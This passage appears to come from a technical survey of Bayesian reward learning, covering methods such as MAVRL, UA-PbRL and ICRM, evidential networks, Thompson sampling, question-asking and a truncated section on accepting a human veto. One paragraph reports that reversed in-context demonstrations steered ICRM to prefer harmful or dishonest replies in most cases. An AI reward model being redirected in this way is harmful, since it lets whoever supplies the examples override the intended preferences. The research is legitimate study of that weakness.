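Xing points out that an even split between two options may occur because people choose almost at random, either because the difference is small or because it is hard to notice, as when a fluent answer contains a subtle error. The Bradley–Terry model treats both cases as a small difference in reward, and comparisons alone aren't enough to distinguish them.

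### Four kinds of feedback, one posterior

MAVRL, the method by Baur and colleagues, combines several kinds of feedback by multiplying their likelihoods. It uses the Bradley–Terry model for comparisons and Ramachandran and Amir's likelihood for demonstrations.

For ratings, MAVRL places a series of cut-off points on the reward scale. The probability of a rating of k is

P(rating = k) = σ(c_k − R) − σ(c_(k−1) − R)

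where R is the total reward of the behaviour and c_(k−1) and c_k are the cut-offs on either side of that rating. With three ratings, cut-offs at −1 and 1, and R = 0.5, the probabilities from lowest to highest are 0.18, 0.44 and 0.38. The cut-offs don't have to be evenly spaced, so the step from 1 to 2 can mean more than the step from 4 to 5. The model also respects the order of the ratings, which a Dirichlet prior over the scores ignores.

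For emergency stops, the method adds up how much worse each action was than the best one available, giving older actions less weight. The probability that the supervisor stops the agent at a given moment is 1 − exp(−h × total), where h is the supervisor's strictness. If h × total is 1, for example, the probability is 63%. A decision to let the agent continue is also evidence, because the supervisor is more likely to allow it when the agent is behaving well.

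MAVRL approximates the posterior because it can't be computed exactly. A neural network takes a state and an action and outputs the mean and variance of a normal distribution for their reward. Training adjusts the network so that rewards drawn from these distributions explain the feedback, while a penalty keeps the distributions close to the prior. A second network estimates Q, which is needed to compute the likelihoods for demonstrations and stops, and another term in the training objective keeps the two networks consistent. The designer doesn't have to decide how much a comparison should count relative to a rating, because the likelihoods determine that. However, Baur and colleagues tune the strength of the penalty, which a strict Bayesian calculation would fix at 1. The width of the distributions therefore depends partly on this setting.

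They tested the method on three small grids and three standard control tasks, including landing a simulated spacecraft. Scores in the table are scaled so that random behaviour gets 0 and an agent trained on the true reward gets 100.

| Task | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Ratings | Stops | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 59 | 80 | 41 | 84 | 100 |
| Grid with sparse rewards | 80 | 95 | 59 | 90 | 100 |
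| Grid with a trap | 78 | 47 | 60 | 46 | 95 |
| Acrobot (swinging up a two-part pendulum) | 74 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 98 |
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 92 | 97 | 100 | 97 | 100 |
| Lunar Lander | 48 | 116 | 57 | 69 | 94 |

The combination did best on all three grids, but it also had much more feedback. On each grid it learned from 64 comparisons, 64 ratings, one demonstration and 256 stops, while each of the other agents received only one of these sets. When Baur and colleagues limited every agent to 64 pieces of feedback in total, the combination scored 62, 53 and 46 on the three grids, and the best single type scored 62, 70 and 75. Much of the combination's advantage on the grids therefore came from the amount of feedback. In the control tasks, it still did about as well as the best single type under an equal limit.

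Learning one shared posterior worked better than training a separate reward model for each type of feedback and averaging the results. The averaged models scored 55 on the cliff grid and 47 on the trap grid. On the grids, MAVRL matched or outperformed a sampler that repeatedly solved the planning problem, and it took about 5 seconds instead of 155.

The combination also made the agent less sensitive to a single faulty source of feedback. On the cliff and sparse-reward grids, the agent kept at least 90% of its score when the researchers corrupted the comparisons, the ratings or the stops. With corrupted demonstrations, it kept only 38% and 50%, respectively. The agent assumed the demonstrator was nearly perfect, so it treated a few careless actions as strong evidence about the reward.

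## Neural networks that output beta distributions

A table of counts treats every case separately, so ten answers about a step on the grid don't help the agent judge the same step from the next cell. The problem is worse with chatbot replies or camera images, because the agent almost never sees the same case twice. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) point out in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* that a learner with one label per case can't estimate a probability unless it assumes that similar cases have similar probabilities.

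A neural network can take a description of a case, x, and output two positive numbers, a(x) and b(x), which are the parameters of a beta distribution for that case. Researchers call this approach evidential deep learning. An ordinary classifier would output only the probability of approval. The network computes a and b from features that all cases share, so when training changes its output for one case, its output for similar cases changes too.

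In a network, however, a + b is whatever the training procedure produces, not a count of real and imaginary answers as it is in a table.

### Variational inference

The usual training method comes from variational inference, which approximates a posterior by searching a convenient family of distributions for the member q with the lowest loss.

loss = E_q[−ln P(feedback | θ)] + KL(q, prior)

The first term, the misfit, is large if q puts much of its probability on approval rates θ that make the feedback unlikely. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the average of ln(q/prior) under q. It is zero if q equals the prior and grows as q moves away from it. The table gives both terms for seven approvals and three disapprovals with a uniform prior.

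| q | Misfit | Distance from prior | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 10.00 | 0 | 10.00 |
| Beta(8, 4) | 6.55 | 0.64 | 7.19 |
| Beta(70, 30) | 6.16 | 1.67 | 7.83 |

The exact posterior, Beta(8, 4), has the lowest loss of all possible distributions. Without the distance term, Beta(70, 30) would have a lower loss, Beta(700, 300) would have a lower one still, and the lowest would come from putting all the probability on 0.7. Bengs and colleagues prove that this happens with the usual loss functions at any sample size, so a network trained on misfit alone learns to be certain even after three answers.

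For a single case, the penalty for distance from the prior applies once, however many answers there are. Networks learn from one example at a time, though, and most evidential methods apply the penalty to every example, multiplied by a weight λ. If all ten answers concern the same case, the penalties with λ = 1/10 add up to one full penalty, and the result is Beta(8, 4) again. With λ = 1, the full penalty applies ten times, and the best distribution is Beta(1.7, 1.3), which contains only as much evidence as one answer.

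### UA-PbRL: avoiding what the teacher rarely compared

An agent may have to learn from a fixed set of comparisons between routes. A route that won its only comparison may be excellent or lucky, but ordinary Bradley–Terry training gives it a high reward either way. *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with UA-PbRL (uncertainty-aware preference-based reinforcement learning). A network gives each route a beta distribution for φ, its chance of beating an average route. If the average route has a reward of 0, a route's reward r is its log-odds of beating the average route.

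r = ln(φ / (1 − φ))

The agent needs a prior for r, so it multiplies the density of φ by the rate at which φ changes with r, which is φ(1 − φ).

p(r) = p(φ) × φ(1 − φ) ∝ φ^a × (1 − φ)^b

For Beta(8, 4), this density peaks at r = ln(8/4) ≈ 0.69. A uniform prior on φ gives only about a 10% chance that r is above 3 or below −3, so even a weak prior stops a single win from producing an extreme reward.

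The agent then finds the most probable rewards by repeating one update for every route. Let s = e^r be the route's strength and s_j an opponent's strength.

new s = [a/(s + 1) + sum over wins of s_j/(s + s_j)] / [b/(s + 1) + sum over losses of 1/(s + s_j)]

Wins against strong opponents add more to the numerator, and losses to weak opponents add more to the denominator. If every opponent is average, each s_j equals 1, the factors of 1/(s + 1) cancel, and the new strength is (a + wins)/(b + losses). The prior thus has the same effect as a wins and b losses against the average route. Xu and colleagues prove that the updates converge to the peak of the posterior from any starting point, if a peak exists.

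This method is less Bayesian than it looks because the agent counts each comparison twice, once to produce the beta distributions and again in the update. A route with seven wins and three losses against average opponents has a prior of Beta(8, 4) and ends with a strength of 15/7, as it would after fourteen wins and six losses from a uniform prior. The printed training objective also scores a lost comparison as −ln φ, but the log-likelihood of a loss is ln(1 − φ). If the code follows the printed formula, seven wins and three losses lead to the same beta distribution as four wins and no losses. For small problems, Xu and colleagues describe a simpler version that avoids this error in the objective by adding 1 to a for each win and 1 to b for each loss.

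A separate network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for the reward of each step. Training draws rewards from this network, updates them a fixed number of times, and moves the network's predictions towards the updated rewards. The updates lead to the same peak from every starting point, so with enough updates all the draws would have the same target and the best standard deviation would be zero. The learned standard deviation therefore depends on stopping early. Xu and colleagues argue that it is still informative, because larger values of a and b should leave less variation between the draws. In a small grid world, it behaved as they hoped, at about 0.002 along a well-covered route and about 0.08 in a region where routes varied widely.

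UA-PbRL uses this spread to choose a cautious policy. It maximises the conditional value at risk (CVaR), here the average of the worst tenth of outcomes. A route that earns 70 nine times out of ten and −60 otherwise has a mean of 57 and a CVaR of −60. A route that always earns 50 has a lower mean but a CVaR of 50, so the cautious agent takes it.

Xu and colleagues tested the method in three simulated mazes where a shortcut led through an area with random disturbances. The table compares the method with ordinary preference learning, which uses one reward model and maximises the average, and with an ensemble of five reward models combined with a cautious policy.

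| Maze | Measure | One model | Ensemble | UA-PbRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reward in the worst tenth of runs | −60.0 | −60.0 | −16.6 |
| 1 | Average steps in the noisy area | 273 | 172 | 86 |
| 2 | Reward in the worst tenth of runs | 42.3 | 48.3 | 53.1 |
| 2 | Average steps in the noisy area | 121 | 98 | 5 |
| 3 | Reward in the worst tenth of runs | 22.7 | 19.2 | 48.9 |
| 3 | Average steps in the noisy area | 71 | 54 | 28 |

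Some of these results varied widely. The result of −16.6 in the first maze, for example, comes from only four training runs and has a standard deviation of 58.9.

The pattern was similar when a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a field with a noisy patch in the middle. UA-PbRL spent 22 steps in the patch on average, compared with 58 for a single reward model and 51 for the ensemble. Its worst-tenth reward was the best of the three (−2,215, against −3,092 and −2,592), but its average reward was the lowest (−1,896, against −1,815 and −1,677). When Xu and colleagues replaced only the learned beta distributions with uniform ones, the robot's steps in the patch rose from 22 to 44. For a simulated swimmer, the same change raised the number from 114 to 252. These increases are the best evidence that the beta network itself contributes something, despite its faults as a posterior.

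The experiments also used comparisons made by real people, in four tasks with simulated running and walking robots and random penalties for risky movements. UA-PbRL had the highest worst-tenth reward in all four. In one walking task it scored 659, and the ensemble scored 407.

To train language models to avoid harmful replies, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 10,000 human comparisons of replies. They then had GPT-4o judge the fine-tuned models' replies to 280 prompts against those of the original models. Distributional preference learning, a rival method, also gives each reply a distribution of rewards, but uses it to represent differences in what the people comparing the replies were looking for.

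| Win rate against the original model | Ordinary training | Distributional preference learning | UA-PbRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion parameters | 53.2% | 60.7% | 61.1% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 59.3% | 62.9% | 65.7% |

With 280 prompts, each percentage has a standard error of about 3 points, so UA-PbRL's lead over distributional preference learning could be chance.

Most of these tests were designed so that rarity signaled danger. The disturbances made routes through the noisy area more varied, so each route appeared in fewer comparisons, and the language data contained fewer harmful replies than safe ones. An agent that avoids whatever the teacher rarely compared will do well under those conditions, but it would also avoid the safe route if that route were the rare one.

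### ICRM: a reward model that reads examples

UA-PbRL learns one fixed set of preferences. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) introduces variational in-context reward modeling (ICRM), which is designed to let a user redirect the reward model without retraining it. The reward model is a language model that reads several example comparisons, called demonstrations, before the prompt and reply it has to score. It gives each reply a utility score u and a confidence score s. For a pair of replies, these scores determine the mean µ and concentration τ of a beta distribution for the probability that a person would prefer the first.

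µ = σ(u₁ − u₂)

τ = softplus(s₁) + softplus(s₂) + 1

The function softplus(x) = ln(1 + e^x) keeps the contributions positive. In the earlier notation, a = µτ and b = (1 − µ)τ. The mean µ is the ordinary Bradley–Terry probability with κ = 1, and the concentration τ is new.

The training loss has the two parts of variational inference. If the person preferred the first reply and the model has read N demonstrations, it is

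loss = ψ(τ) − ψ(µτ) + λ(N) × KL(Beta(µτ, (1 − µ)τ), Beta(1, 1))

The digamma function ψ is the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function, and ψ(τ) − ψ(µτ) is the average of −ln θ under the beta distribution. The penalty weight is λ(N) = λ/N, where N is the number of demonstrations, so the pull towards the uniform prior weakens as N grows. During training, N ranged from 1 to 16.

On RM-Bench, a test of whether reward models pick the better of two replies, ICRM's accuracy rose from 60.5% with one demonstration to 70.8% with 64. Most of the gain came from the chat questions, where accuracy rose from 48.2% to 70.1%. An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model scored 70.2% without demonstrations, so the demonstrations mainly brought ICRM up to that model's level. The Bradley–Terry model's score fell to 67.8% when given the same 64 demonstrations.

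ICRM's main advantage is that demonstrations can change which preference it follows. When Hong and colleagues reversed the labels in the demonstrations to favour harmful or dishonest replies, ICRM followed the reversed preference in up to 89% of cases. They note that this makes misuse possible and recommend controls on who can supply demonstrations. When they mixed examples that favoured answering with examples that favoured refusing, the model's preference shifted gradually as the proportions changed.

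Hong and colleagues measured this gradual response in a further experiment. They reversed a share r of the demonstrations, from none to all in steps of 10%, and recorded how often the model chose the reversed preference in a set of moral dilemmas. The average gap between that frequency and r was 0.099 with 8 demonstrations and 0.076 with 64, lower than for a general language model acting as a judge. They call this calibration, though the term usually means that events given a probability of 70% happen 70% of the time. If 30% of the labels are reversed because the teacher made mistakes, a good learner should recover the majority preference and follow it every time. Such a learner would have an average gap of about 0.18, worse than ICRM. The test therefore suits a user who wants a blend of two standards, but it penalises an agent that corrects for errors.

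### What ICRM's concentration measures

Hong and colleagues say that τ reflects the amount of evidence. Their own theorem allows a check. For one observed preference, the misfit is the average of −ln θ, so minimising the loss is the same as minimising the distance between the model's beta distribution and a density proportional to

prior × θ^(1/λ(N))

This is again a beta density. With a prior of Beta(a₀, b₀), the loss is lowest at Beta(a₀ + 1/λ(N), b₀), as if the person had expressed the preference 1/λ(N) times. The table gives the optimum under a uniform prior for λ = 1 and for λ = 0.1, the value Hong and colleagues chose for their main experiments.

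| Demonstrations | Optimum with λ = 1 | Mean | Optimum with λ = 0.1 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beta(2, 1) | 0.667 | Beta(11, 1) | 0.917 |
| 4 | Beta(5, 1) | 0.833 | Beta(41, 1) | 0.976 |
| 16 | Beta(17, 1) | 0.944 | Beta(161, 1) | 0.994 |

Hong and colleagues also value this theorem because it gives a finite best gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected replies. For Beta(17, 1), that gap is ln 17, or about 2.8. Under the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, a wider gap always fits a single comparison better, so training can increase the gap without limit.

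But the formula depends on the number of demonstrations, not their content. Sixteen demonstrations give Beta(17, 1) whether all of them favour short replies or eight favour short replies and eight favour long ones. In this analysis, the penalty schedule sets the model's confidence, and the designer chose that schedule before the model received any input.

In exact counting, too, every answer raises the concentration, whatever it is. But those answers all concern the same approval rate, and disagreement among them moves the mean. ICRM's demonstrations concern other prompts, and Hong and colleagues say that these demonstrations are not repeated observations of the pair in question. For a question about tact, an example about arithmetic adds as much to the optimal τ as an example about tact does.

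Training on a whole dataset weakens this result, because the network can't fit each comparison separately. Suppose the network treats a large group of pairs alike, all with N demonstrations, and people chose the first reply in a fraction p of them. The optimum for the group follows from a general result in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen, Ryu and colleagues, 2024).

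Beta(a₀ + p/λ(N), b₀ + (1 − p)/λ(N))

With N = 16, λ = 1 and p = 0.75, this is Beta(13, 5), with a mean of 0.72. The mean now depends on the labels, and through them on the demonstrations. If conflicting demonstrations make people's choices harder to predict, p and µ both move towards one half. But the concentration is still 18 however many pairs the group contains, so pooling corrects the mean while the schedule still determines τ.

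A real network won't reach the optimum exactly, so its τ may vary with the content of the demonstrations. Hong and colleagues did not test whether that variation tracks the evidence. Their accuracy and calibration results depend only on µ, which determines which reply has the higher utility. They also trained a version with a constant penalty weight of 0.1, for which the optimal τ is 12 at every N. Its average gap on a set of safety comparisons still fell from 0.20 with 4 demonstrations to 0.14 with 32, so demonstrations can improve the model's choices without a schedule that raises τ. Weakening the penalty as N grows gave a smaller gap at 32 demonstrations (0.10) but a larger one at 4 (0.24). Without any penalty, the beta version did no better than an ordinary Bradley–Terry model trained on demonstrations (0.25 and 0.26 at 32), which suggests that the benefit came from the pull towards the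 prior.

Only the mathematics experiment used the confidence scores after training. Hong and colleagues trained a small language model to solve problems, using softplus(s) × u as the reward for each solution. They had first given ICRM eight pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to other problems. The table gives the trained model's accuracy on the 500 problems in MATH500.

| Source of reward | Accuracy |
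|---|---|
| No further training | 37.2% |
| Checking the final answer | 50.4% |
| Bradley–Terry reward model | 51.4% |
| ICRM with λ = 0.5 | 50.2% |
| ICRM with λ = 0.1 | 53.8% |

ICRM clearly provides a usable reward here, but the evidence that it is better than the alternatives is weak. Each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and the advantage disappears with λ = 0.5. The reward formula, which Hong and colleagues call a heuristic, also depends on an arbitrary zero point for the utilities. The loss constrains only differences between utilities, so subtracting 1 from all of them leaves every µ unchanged, but it can change which solution earns the higher reward. For example, two solutions with utilities of 1 and 0.6 and confidence factors of 1 and 2 earn rewards of 1 and 1.2 before the subtraction, and 0 and −0.8 after it.

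### The case against evidential networks

ICRM's difficulty with τ is an instance of a general problem. If approvals turn out to be more or less common than a network predicted, the data show that its probabilities are wrong. But one label per case can't show that a concentration is wrong, because Beta(2, 2) and Beta(20, 20) predict a single answer equally well. Bengs and colleagues conclude that there is no true concentration for a network to learn from examples in the way it learns probabilities, and that the penalty weight ends up determining the concentration.

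In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) survey such methods and propose a standard of comparison. If an ordinary network were trained on each of many fresh datasets of the same size, its predictions for a given case would vary, showing how much a prediction depends on the particular sample. A faithful beta distribution should match that variation. Jürgens and colleagues find that the distributions from evidential networks do not match it in classification, regression or count prediction. Some of the methods they examine measure fit to the data using only the mean prediction, so every concentration fits equally well.

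Shen and colleagues' formula shows the mismatch most simply. If the teacher approves of a step 70% of the time and λ = 0.1, the ideal network outputs Beta(1 + 7, 1 + 3), or Beta(8, 4), which is the correct posterior after ten answers. The network would output the same distribution after ten million answers, when the uncertainty about the rate should be almost gone. In experiments with image classifiers, Shen and colleagues found that more training data raised accuracy but left the measured epistemic uncertainty almost constant. The estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, which should depend only on the randomness in the data, changed with λ.

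The critics have also made mistakes. Shen and colleagues show that two of Bengs and colleagues' proofs set the entropy of a distribution concentrated on a single point to zero instead of minus infinity. Once this is corrected, the theorem that a very small λ always makes the learner too certain too early no longer holds. The other theorem, that uncertainty fails to vanish when λ is large, holds for every positive λ. Bengs and colleagues' simulation also supports their criticism less than it seems to. With λ = 1, the uncertainty fell from 9.6 bits after ten observations to 3.2 after 100,000, about the rate at which an exact posterior narrows. This suggests that the simulation applied the penalty once per dataset, whereas the criticised methods apply it once per example.

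One possible remedy is to let λ shrink as data accumulate. For repeated answers about one case, λ = 1/n restores exact counting, as calculated above. Bengs and colleagues considered this idea and objected that someone outside the learner would still control its uncertainty. This objection matters when cases differ, because nobody can say how many of a million training examples are relevant to a new one. ICRM's schedule doesn't solve this problem, since its N is the number of demonstrations in the model's context, not the amount of training data.

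Posterior Networks, a method that Shen and colleagues include in their tests, tries to estimate the missing number. It learns how densely the training examples of each class fill the space of features and sets the parameters to

a = a₀ + (number of approved examples) × (density of approved examples near x)

and likewise for b. This is close to counting neighbours, and an unfamiliar case should end up near the prior. In practice, Shen and colleagues found no clear advantage over networks that output a and b directly, and they report that density models may work poorly even with a moderate number of features.

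A more successful defence of these networks uses a + b only to rank cases by uncertainty, not to count evidence. As Jürgens and colleagues note, many applications need to know only which of two cases is more uncertain. Evidential networks often work well for spotting inputs unlike the training data. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the networks' similarity to an existing detection method, which trains a network to give a high total score to familiar inputs and a low one to others. The detectors worked best with very small values of λ, which push the concentration on familiar inputs into the thousands. A designer could reasonably use such a network to flag strange requests for review, but not to conclude that Beta(8, 4) represents ten answers.

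### Ensembles and other rivals

The problem, according to Shen and colleagues, is that training a single network leaves out the uncertainty about which network the data support. An ensemble represents that uncertainty by training several networks from different random starting points, or on different random subsets of the data, and measuring how far their predictions differ. Suppose five networks put a step's approval rate at 0.60, 0.65, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80. The mean is 0.7 and the variance 0.005, and the beta distribution with the same mean and variance has a concentration of

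0.7 × 0.3 / 0.005 − 1 = 41

which gives roughly Beta(29, 12). If more data bring the predictions closer together, the variance falls and the concentration rises, without anyone choosing a schedule. This works only if the networks agree where data are plentiful and disagree where they are scarce. Shen and colleagues state this as an assumption, and it can fail, since five networks of the same design may make the same mistake about an unfamiliar case.

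Running several networks for every prediction takes a lot of computation. Distillation trains one more network to output a distribution that matches the ensemble's predictions, so most of the extra computation happens during training. The final network has the same form as an evidential one, but it is trained to match a meaningful target, the ensemble's predictions. In Shen and colleagues' tests on images, distilled networks were better than the standard evidential methods at detecting unfamiliar inputs and at flagging their own wrong answers, particularly in the harder task with 100 classes. Their own version distils networks trained on random subsets of the data. It was among the best at both, and its epistemic uncertainty did fall as the data grew.

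The few comparisons for reward learning so far suggest the opposite. In Xu and colleagues' robot and maze tests, UA-PbRL was more cautious than an ensemble of five reward models. Xu and colleagues also object that nobody has explained how disagreement within an ensemble relates to uncertainty in human preferences. Their comparison doesn't settle which source of uncertainty is better, because the two systems also learn rewards differently, and the ensemble wasn't distilled or its members trained on different subsets of the data.

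Bayesian reward models are a third option. One version applies the normal approximation from the previous section to the small set of weights that fine-tuning adjusted in a language model. Hong and colleagues cite work that uses the resulting uncertainty when a system generates many replies and picks the one with the highest reward, which tends to select replies the reward model overrates. They tested ICRM against conventional reward models and language-model judges but not against an ensemble or a Bayesian reward model, so it is unknown whether its beta distributions represent uncertainty better than either.

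## Using the distribution to explore, ask or defer

An agent with a posterior over candidate tasks can score each action by its expected reward, which is the sum of the action's reward under each task multiplied by that task's probability. On the grid, suppose the agent has stepped right from the centre and the teacher has said "right". Each goal in columns 4 and 5 then has a probability of 0.086, and every other goal has just under 0.01. If a correct move has a reward of 1, another step to the right has an expected reward of 0.43, the probability that the goal is in column 5. The expected reward is 0.40 for moving up or down, 0.14 for moving left and 0.09 for staying put, so the agent should step right again.

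This rule uses only an average over the tasks, as with a single bet. The rest of the distribution matters only if the agent maximises its worst outcomes, as UA-PbRL does, or can still learn something by trying an action, asking a question or letting a person overrule it.

### Thompson sampling

*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three actions. The agent started with uniform priors and has tried two of the actions a thousand times each and the third only five times.

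| Action | Successes | Posterior | Mean | Probability that it is the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 of 1,000 | Beta(601, 401) | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 400 of 1,000 | Beta(401, 601) | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 2 of 5 | Beta(3, 4) | 0.43 | 0.18 |

A greedy agent, which always takes the action with the highest mean, would probably choose action 1 forever, even though action 3 has an 18% chance of being better. Some agents explore by occasionally picking an action at random, but this wastes as many tries on action 2 as it gives to action 3.

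Thompson sampling, proposed in 1933 for clinical trials, chooses each action with exactly the probability that it is the best one, given the evidence so far. The agent draws one random success rate from each action's beta distribution and takes the action with the highest draw. If the draws are 0.61, 0.39 and 0.68, for example, it takes action 3 and then updates that action's counts. The agent has to draw success rates rather than outcomes, because an agent that drew outcomes would keep returning to action 2 however well it knew the rates.

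A greedy agent can also get stuck on the worst action. Suppose three actions have true success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the agent starts with the third and succeeds twice. Its estimate for that action is then 0.75, while its estimates for the untried actions are still 0.5. More tries bring the 0.75 estimate towards 0.7, which is above 0.5, so the agent is unlikely ever to try the others.

Thompson sampling does not adjust for how much time is left. In the table, the agent picks action 3 with probability 0.18 even on its last try. That choice gives up 0.17 of expected reward, and the agent can no longer use what it learns. The method therefore suits long tasks better than short ones.

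If the outcomes are a teacher's approvals, this version treats approval as the reward. An agent with a list of candidate tasks can instead draw one from its posterior, follow the best plan for that task for a while, update on the feedback and draw again.

### Sampling two options to compare

When the feedback consists of comparisons, the agent has to choose two options to show the teacher. *Multi-dueling Bandits with Dependent Arms* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2017) presents the Self-Sparring algorithm, which keeps a beta distribution for each option's chance of winning a comparison. The agent runs Thompson sampling twice to pick two options and asks the teacher which is better. In the simplest version, it then adds 1 to the winner's a and 1 to the loser's b.

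Sui and colleagues proved that the algorithm settles on the best option if the options have a consistent ranking and the win probabilities are not too far from a linear function of quality. The beta distributions are not ordinary posteriors, because an option's early and late results are not exchangeable. Its opponents get stronger as the algorithm picks weak options less often, so its chance of winning falls. In the long run, each distribution settles around the option's chance of beating the best one.

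*Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Wei and colleagues, 2019) extends this idea to multi-step behaviour. The agent must learn both the rewards and the effects of its actions. In each round, it draws a possible reward function and a possible set of effects from its posteriors and computes the best policy for that combination, then repeats the process with fresh draws to get a second policy. It carries out both policies, the teacher says which of the two resulting trajectories was better, and the agent updates its posteriors.

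The agent learns the effects of actions by Dirichlet counting. Rewards are harder to learn, because the teacher judges whole routes and the agent has to infer which steps account for the judgment. Let x list how many more times the second route took each step than the first, and let y be ½ if the teacher preferred the second route and −½ otherwise. Novoseller and colleagues assume that the probability of preferring the second route is ½ plus the difference in reward, a linear alternative to the Bradley–Terry model. The agent can then treat y as a numerical rating of the difference x and update a normal distribution over rewards.

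precision = λI + Σ x xᵀ

mean = precision⁻¹ × Σ y x

Here λ is the prior precision and I is the identity matrix. Suppose λ = 1 and the teacher compares two routes. The first takes step P twice, the second takes step Q twice, and the teacher prefers the second. The estimated reward of Q rises from 0 to 0.11, and the estimated reward of P falls from 0 to −0.11. The variance of the difference between the two rewards drops from 2 to 0.22, but the variance of their sum stays at 2 because the comparison doesn't show whether both steps are good or both are bad.

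The guarantee concerns regret, which is the expected reward the agent loses by not following the best policy from the start. With high probability, both sampled policies converge to the best one. With S states, A actions and T steps, the expected regret eventually grows at the rate

S × √(2AT log A)

The average loss per step therefore shrinks towards zero, halving each time T quadruples. The proof holds only if the agent draws rewards from a distribution somewhat wider than the posterior above.

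The theorem shows that the agent eventually learns, but it doesn't show that the agent learns quickly. On a grid with 25 cells and five actions, the formula gives a regret bound of about 100√T. Under the linear model, two routes can differ in reward by at most ½, so with ten-step routes the regret can never exceed T/20. The formula improves on that limit only after about four million steps, or 200,000 comparisons.

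The method learned much faster in practice when Novoseller and colleagues tested it in three small simulated environments with simulated teachers. It clearly outperformed an earlier preference-based method and came close to a Thompson sampler that was given the true rewards. One environment, RiverSwim, has a small reward that is easy to find and a larger one that is hard to reach. Most versions of the method did best there with a teacher whose κ was 1 rather than with the nearly error-free one, because accurate comparisons made it harder to move on from the small reward.

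### What one question is worth

An agent using Thompson sampling explores without calculating what it will gain. When the agent can ask the teacher a question, it can often calculate the gain exactly. Suppose there are two candidate tasks, A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. The agent earns 1 for choosing the right task and 0 otherwise, so if it doesn't ask, it should choose A, with an expected reward of 0.7. It could first ask a teacher who is right 80% of the time.

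| Answer | Probability of this answer | Probability of A afterwards | Best choice | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A" | 0.62 | 0.903 | A | 0.903 |
| "B" | 0.38 | 0.368 | B | 0.632 |

The expected payoff after asking is 0.62 × 0.903 + 0.38 × 0.632 = 0.80. This is 0.10 higher than without asking, so the agent should ask if the act of asking reduces the payoff by less than 0.10.

The result equals the teacher's accuracy because the agent ends up doing whatever the teacher says. If the more probable task has probability p and the teacher's error rate is ε, below one half, then

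value of one question = 1 − ε − p, or 0 if that is negative

At p = 0.9, asking this teacher a single question has no value. Even if the teacher answers "B", task A still has a probability of 0.69, so the agent would choose A either way.

### When to stop asking

A question that is worthless by itself can be useful as the first of two. At p = 0.9, two answers of "B" in a row would raise the probability that B is better to 0.64, making B the better choice. The option to ask a second time raises the expected payoff from 0.900 to 0.928. An agent that looks only one question ahead would stop asking too early.

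The complete rule compares stopping now with asking once more and then continuing in the best way. If each question costs c, the value of being in a state where A has probability p is

V(p) = the larger of max(p, 1 − p) and −c + P("A") × V(p after "A") + P("B") × V(p after "B")

With c = 0.05 and the same teacher, an agent that starts with a probability of 0.7 that A is the right task should ask until the probability of A reaches 0.90 or the probability of B reaches 0.87. On average it asks 1.6 questions, chooses the right task 90% of the time and earns 0.81 after subtracting c for each question. Asking exactly one question would earn 0.75. These figures assume the teacher's mistakes are independent.

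*Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (Moradi Kalarde, Toroghi and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar calculation, with a Beta(1, 1) prior on each problem's success rate, to decide which problem a language model should attempt next. Accuracy was higher than with standard training in all 42 of the paper's comparisons.

### Choosing whom to ask

Teachers can differ in price as well as reliability. Suppose an expert who is right 95% of the time charges 0.15 per question. Asking the expert once earns 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.80, which is better than asking the 80% teacher once but slightly worse than asking that teacher as often as necessary.

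Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2026), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, study this choice in what they call the hidden-utility bandit. At each step the agent either acts, and sees which item results but not its value, or pays a teacher's fee to learn which of two items that teacher prefers. Each teacher follows the Bradley–Terry model with their own κ. The agent keeps a posterior over the items' values and over which items each action produces. The paper's method, Active Teacher Selection (ATS), searches through possible sequences of actions, questions and answers to find the next step with the highest long-term value. Barnett and colleagues' method for choosing teachers looks only one question ahead, in a setting where the agent collects no rewards while it asks.

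In the first test of ATS, a simulated system recommended conferences to a student. Three conferences published different mixtures of three kinds of paper, and the system could ask three professors, with κ of 0, 0.01 and 50, which kinds were more relevant. The only penalty for asking was that the system made no recommendation that day. Over 20 versions of the problem, ATS earned more discounted reward and estimated the papers' relevance more accurately than systems that explored at random for 50, 100 or 200 steps and then stopped learning. When ATS chose when to ask but the professor was picked at random, it usually failed to identify the best conference.

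But the settings favoured ATS. The competing systems relied on the professor with κ = 0.01, who would pick the better of two kinds of paper only 52% of the time even if they differed by 8 points. Mistakes can reveal the size of a difference in reward, but measuring that size to within about a point would take some 40,000 answers from this professor, and each run lasted 1,000 steps. Most of the benefit of choosing a professor probably came from being able to choose the accurate one.

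The second test simulated a COVID-19 vaccine trial. The actions were two vaccines and no vaccine, and the "teachers" were a symptom survey, an antigen test and a PCR test, with costs based on prices of $1.20, $42 and $62. ATS identified the better vaccine with few tests. The systems with a fixed exploration period also identified it, but spent too much on testing. A system that assigned the three options at random and never tested anyone earned slightly more reward than ATS, but learned nothing about which vaccine worked. Reward during the trial was therefore a poor measure of success. If the designers want to know which vaccine is better after the trial ends, they have to include the value of that knowledge in the reward.

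### When to accept a veto

An agent can also announce an action before taking it and let a person stop it. Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability p > 1/2 and −1 otherwise, and stopping it is worth 0. The person makes the wrong decision with probability ε, whether the action is good or bad.

acting without asking = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

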